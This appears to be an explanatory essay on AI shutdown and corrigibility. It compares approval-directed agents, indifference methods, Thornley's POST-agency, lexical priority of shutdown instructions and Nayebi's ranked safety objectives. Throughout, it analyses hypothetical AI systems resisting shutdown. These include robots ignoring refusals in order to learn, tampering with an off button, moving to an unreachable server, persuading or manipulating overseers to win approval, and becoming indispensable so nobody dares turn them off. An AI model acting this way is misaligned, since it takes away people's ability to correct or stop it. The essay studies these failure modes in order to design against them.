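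Someone also has to decide how to use better predictions, and the data don't determine which use a court should prefer. Angelova and colleagues calculate that automated decisions could prevent about 300 offences a year at the judges' existing release rates, saving society about $2.8 million. Or the court could release everyone, about 1,950 more people a year, and still have a lower misconduct rate among those it released. They value these additional releases at about $58 million a year in earnings and government benefits.

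If a robot makes many similar decisions, the missing outcomes also give it a reason to ignore the switch. Suppose it thinks the average value of the actions Harriet refuses is equally likely to be −10 or 6. The expected value is −2, so the evidence condition holds and the robot should accept a single refusal. But if ignoring one refusal would show it which figure is right, it might do better to ignore her. It loses 2 on average by doing so, but it then has a half chance of learning that the figure is 6 and gaining 6 by ignoring the next refusal too, which is worth 3. So the robot does better to ignore her now as long as it expects her to refuse at least once more.

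## Payoffs defined by the human's approval or instruction

A robot would have no reason to ignore a refusal if the refusal itself made the action bad. One payoff from the previous section does this by making an action worth 1 if Harriet would allow it and −1 if she would stop it.

Deferring then has a payoff of 1 after "on" and 0 after "off", so its expected payoff is P(on). The expected payoff of acting directly is P(on) − P(off). Δ is therefore the smaller of P(on) and P(off), which is never negative. Her answer has a correlation of 1 with the payoff, and the robot does best to defer regardless of what it believes about hotels or how many mistakes she makes.

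The table applies this payoff to Russell's hotel example.

| How Harriet answers | Δ with the approval payoff | What deferring is worth to Harriet |
|---|---|---|
| Rationally | 0.4 | 18 |
| By tossing a coin | 0.5 | 5 |
| By approving only the bad hotels | 0.4 | −8 |

The robot's incentive to ask the human depends only on how unpredictable her answer is, so it is largest when she decides by tossing a coin. If an action were instead worth −1 whenever lightning would have stopped it, the robot would have just as good a reason to let lightning determine whether it acts.

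### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has defended a more careful version of the idea. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, with an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur usually predicts the rating and asks Hugh only when Hugh would rate asking highly. The essay recommends that Hugh sometimes rate asking highly when the stakes are high, even if Arthur already knows what he wants, because Arthur will then also ask when it mistakenly thinks it does.

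One advantage is that design mistakes should do less damage. An agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, but if Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur just works carelessly. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* extends the argument to an agent that has firm instructions to turn off but believes it could serve its user better by staying on. The agent turns off if the user would rate that more highly. Its confidence in its own plan makes no difference unless the user would take that confidence into account, whereas a robot in an assistance game stops deferring once it has learned everything it can about the human's utility. The disadvantage is that Arthur can't use any insight that Hugh wouldn't recognise, so in chess it plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good.

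Approval also has to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a rating of 1 and everything else 0, Arthur drives across, because crossing is probably the best action. In the off-switch game with payoffs of 1 and −1, Δ would be only 0.01, so the robot would cross without asking if asking reduced its payoff by more than 0.01, however many people were in the car. The essay suggests that Hugh give a bad rating to taking the risk at all, or make his ratings reflect how bad each outcome would be. Either way, he has to compare a collapse with a delay, so his ratings need much of the structure of a utility function.

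### Changing what the human would say

A robot whose payoff is the human's approval gains by getting her to approve more often. In the earlier example, Robbie's persuasive wording raised the share of hotels that Harriet accepts from 60 to 80 per cent. Asking persuasively is therefore worth 0.8 to Robbie and asking neutrally 0.6, even though persuasion leaves Harriet worse off by her original preferences. Robbie would get the highest possible payoff if she never refused.

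Christiano's design avoids one form of this problem. Arthur chooses each action by its predicted rating, ignoring its effect on later ratings, so it has no reason to influence Hugh's opinions in advance. But Christiano would prefer to train such agents on people's actual ratings, which gives the agent a reason to influence whoever looks at a proposal. According to Arbital, the agent would optimise its proposals so that "merely viewing them" distorts the person's judgement, and some researchers consider this a fatal flaw.

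Arthur might also find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them. Christiano proposes choosing Arthur's internal steps by approval too, since Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for his own blind spots. This helps only if Hugh can judge the steps better than the action.

Other designs try to make the robot indifferent to the human's answer. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses two of them. Utility indifference compensates the robot for whatever it loses by being told to shut down. Causal indifference scores each plan twice, once as though the instruction had been set to "on" and once as though it had been set to "off", and adds the scores. Persuasion can't raise the total, because it changes only how often each case occurs. But for the same reason, the robot gains nothing by giving the human the information she needs to answer well.

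### The answer she would have given anyway

A different reply is to define the payoff by the answer Harriet would have given without the robot's influence. Arbital suggests a standard of this kind, namely what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk "under completely normal conditions".

Suppose, then, that a hotel is worth 1 if Harriet would accept it when asked neutrally and −1 if she wouldn't. When asked persuasively, she accepts 80 per cent of hotels, but a quarter of those are worth −1, so asking persuasively is now worth only 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, compared with 0.6 for asking neutrally. Her actual answer is also once again only evidence about the payoff, and it may be too weak to justify deferring. In Neth's example, where Harriet would accept 90 per cent of the hotels, booking without asking is worth 0.8. Deferring is worth 0.9 − ε, where ε is the probability that her actual answer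 differs from her uninfluenced one. Robbie should therefore defer only if ε is at most 10 per cent.

The reply therefore restores a standard that is independent of the answer Harriet actually gives. That standard can still reflect her errors, because her uninfluenced answer might be wrong about what is good for her. It also needs a neutral question as a baseline, and in the poetry experiment neither question was the natural one. If Harriet's answers are as sensitive to wording as the students' were, whoever chooses the "neutral" question also determines the payoff.

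Removing the robot's influence on the human's answer can also keep her from learning what the robot knows. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, a human who has heard nothing from the robot refuses to run any code on version 1.0, including the legacy code that would be worth 3 to her. If her uninformed answer defines the payoff, the robot should not run that code, although she would approve it as soon as she learned which code it was. Christiano's account of good approval, as described on Arbital, instead requires an overseer to know everything the agent knows in order to evaluate its action well. A designer who wants informed but uninfluenced answers has to say which kinds of information count as influence, which again raises the problem of defining considered judgement.

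### A robot with no preference about when it stops

Designers could instead remove the robot's interest in how long it runs. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run is everything the agent does before it shuts down. The agent has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, however much either is improved, and chooses between them at random. Incomplete preferences made it harder to serve Harriet, but here designers give them to the robot on purpose.

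Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of run is. Suppose a robot wants only paperclips. It makes 5 if it is shut down early and 100 if it isn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. By giving up one paperclip, it can tamper with the button and cut the chance of an early shutdown to 1 per cent. An ordinary maximiser would tamper, because its expected output rises from 52.5 to about 98. Thornley's robot compares only runs of the same length. Tampering gives it 4 paperclips instead of 5 in a short run and 99 instead of 100 in a long one, so it leaves the button alone.

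This robot does not rely on the human's choice as evidence about its payoff. She can press the button wisely, by mistake or at random, and the robot's goal can be worthless to her. Thornley considers this an advantage, because even what counts as resisting shutdown depends on complex human preferences. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resisting, but avoiding it by satisfying her does not. A rule about the length of runs is simpler and may be easier to train. Thornley's method gives agents less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and it worked in tests on simple agents.

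The proposal also isn't subject to the argument in *The Veto Variable* that an agent with a settled goal gains by weakening people's power to override it. That argument depends on the agent having complete preferences, and an agent without them can't count running longer as a gain.

Robbie had a reason to guard against lightning but not against Harriet, whereas Thornley's robot wouldn't give up anything to prevent either from stopping it. It also has no reason to avoid becoming harder to shut down as a side effect. If moving to a remote server would let it produce more paperclips in runs of every length, the robot would move, even if nobody could reach it there. Thornley presents the idea as a third line of defence, for cases where designers have failed to align the agent fully or to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

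### Ranking the instruction above the task

In their December 2025 paper, Benavoli and colleagues keep the robot's preference about shutdown but make it depend on the human's instruction. The human prefers the robot to shut down if she has told it to, and to stay on if she has told it to stay on. They show that if this preference is independent of the task, no fixed preference about shutdown works for the robot. A robot that always prefers to be on will block some shutdowns, and one that always prefers to be off will cause some. Developers could produce such a robot by accident if their training data don't record what the person had said, because the robot would then learn whichever preference is more common in the data.

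The simplest payoff with this property is the value of the task plus a bonus for following the instruction. Suppose each task is worth at most 10 and the bonus is 15. A robot with one task never gains by evading shutdown, but a robot with three tasks could gain 30 and lose only 15. Enough tasks will outweigh any finite bonus. An infinite bonus makes the robot useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, and the robot gets the same payoff whether it does its task well or badly.

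Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the instruction lexical priority: the robot first compares its options by whether they follow the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. No number of tasks can then justify evading a shutdown, but among the options that comply, the robot still prefers a task worth 5 to one worth 3.

The objection to a finite bonus holds only if the total value of the tasks at stake can grow without limit. If the robot discounts each successive task by a further 1 per cent, tasks worth at most 10 each can never add up to more than 1,000, so a bonus of 1,001 is enough to outweigh them.

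Lexical priority also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues mention a robot that ranks "do not kill" first and so refuses to drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier to handle, since the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare a safe state for the system to enter. But if the robot isn't certain that its shutdown mechanism will work, and ranks the probability of complying first, it should put even a small improvement in that probability ahead of all its tasks.

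The instruction no longer has to be evidence about the task. In the model, human error affects only the value of the task, and Harriet's preference about shutdown always matches what she said. If she says "shut down" because she misheard a question, shutdown still counts as her preference. The model cannot represent an instruction that she would regret.

The instruction also arrives before the robot moves, so the model leaves out any attempt by the robot to influence it. A robot that could influence the instruction would be able to comply fully with either one, so it would prefer the one that allowed more valuable work, usually "stay on". Lexical priority gives the robot a reason to obey the instruction it receives, but no reason to avoid influencing which instruction Harriet gives.

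Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the robot five objectives in descending order of weight: waiting for the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The payoff for the first objective is 1 if the robot waits and −1 if it acts without asking or shuts itself off. This payoff doesn't depend on the human's answer, so her choice doesn't have to be informative for the robot to wait. Nayebi proves that in a single round the robot always waits, however error-prone the human is and whatever each of them can observe.

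The third objective stops the robot from lying to get a "yes", but the robot can still choose which truths to mention. Among true messages that do equally well on the other safety objectives, it would choose whichever helps most with the task. Nayebi suggests measuring task success with an ordinary reward learned from human feedback.

This ranking is a weighted sum with finite weights, though Nayebi calls it lexicographic. The ranking holds in one round because the task payoff has an upper limit. Over many rounds, the difficulty that Benavoli and colleagues describe returns. Nayebi's theorem for repeated play requires each safety margin to be larger than 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and B is an upper limit on the size of one round's payoff. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is always smaller than that objective's weight, and B is always more than 4.5 times that weight.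 The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1, which means the robot values a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now. Widening the gaps between the weights, as Nayebi suggests for robots that care more about the future, can't raise this limit on γ because it also raises B.

Nayebi states explicitly that waiting for the human and benefiting her are logically independent. A robot can do good without satisfying the requirements for accepting correction, or satisfy them and still do harm on average. For example, Nayebi's robot waits for an answer from the Harriet who approves only bad hotels, even though waiting is worth −8 to her.

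### Obeying, and asking at the right time

To show that waiting does good, Nayebi has to add assumptions about the human, which come from Carey and Everitt. They separate three conditions that the off-switch theorem runs together:

- Obedience: if the human asks for shutdown, the system and anything it has created shut down.
- Vigilance: the human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for her, on average, given what she can observe.
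- Caution: shutting down would not leave her with a negative expected utility.

The third condition excludes a robot that makes itself so indispensable that nobody dares to turn it off. Carey and Everitt prove that when all three conditions hold, the human's expected utility is at least zero. She asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the robot obeys, so her average result is at least as good as if it had shut down at once. Caution guarantees that the expected utility of shutting down at once is not negative.

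Vigilance satisfies only the half of the evidence condition that concerns "on". A human who refuses every action, good or bad, is perfectly vigilant. Her refusals no longer have to be evidence that an action is bad, because the robot's obedience is a separate requirement.

In another respect, vigilance is stricter than the evidence condition, because it has to hold in every situation and not just on average. The frugal Harriet is vigilant even though she refuses some good hotels. The Harriet who approves hotels worth as little as −30 is not vigilant, but Robbie should still defer to her.

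Carey and Everitt also give a reason for obedience that doesn't depend on the robot's ignorance. They describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out from her behaviour what she really wants, and then does the opposite of what she says. It shuts down exactly when that is best for her. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, it would leave her worse off than having no chatbot. They prove that a robot protects its user against every such change of mind that leaves her vigilant if and only if the robot is obedient and ensures her vigilance. Such a robot could still manipulate people into giving it more computing power while it cured cancer, and a vigilant human would let it continue because the overall result was good.

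The definitions of vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt point out that designers who had access to that utility could build a robot to maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions. They hope people can get close enough to vigilance through other methods, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person who must approve it.

Nayebi presents the five objectives as a way to avoid relying on "an ill-defined human utility oracle". The proof that the robot waits doesn't rely on one, but the proof that waiting benefits the human assumes that the human is vigilant. When Bob, newly converted to conspiracy theories, tells the system to continue, he is vigilant by his new preferences but not by his old ones. An obedient system obeys him either way, and its obedience doesn't show which preferences should count.
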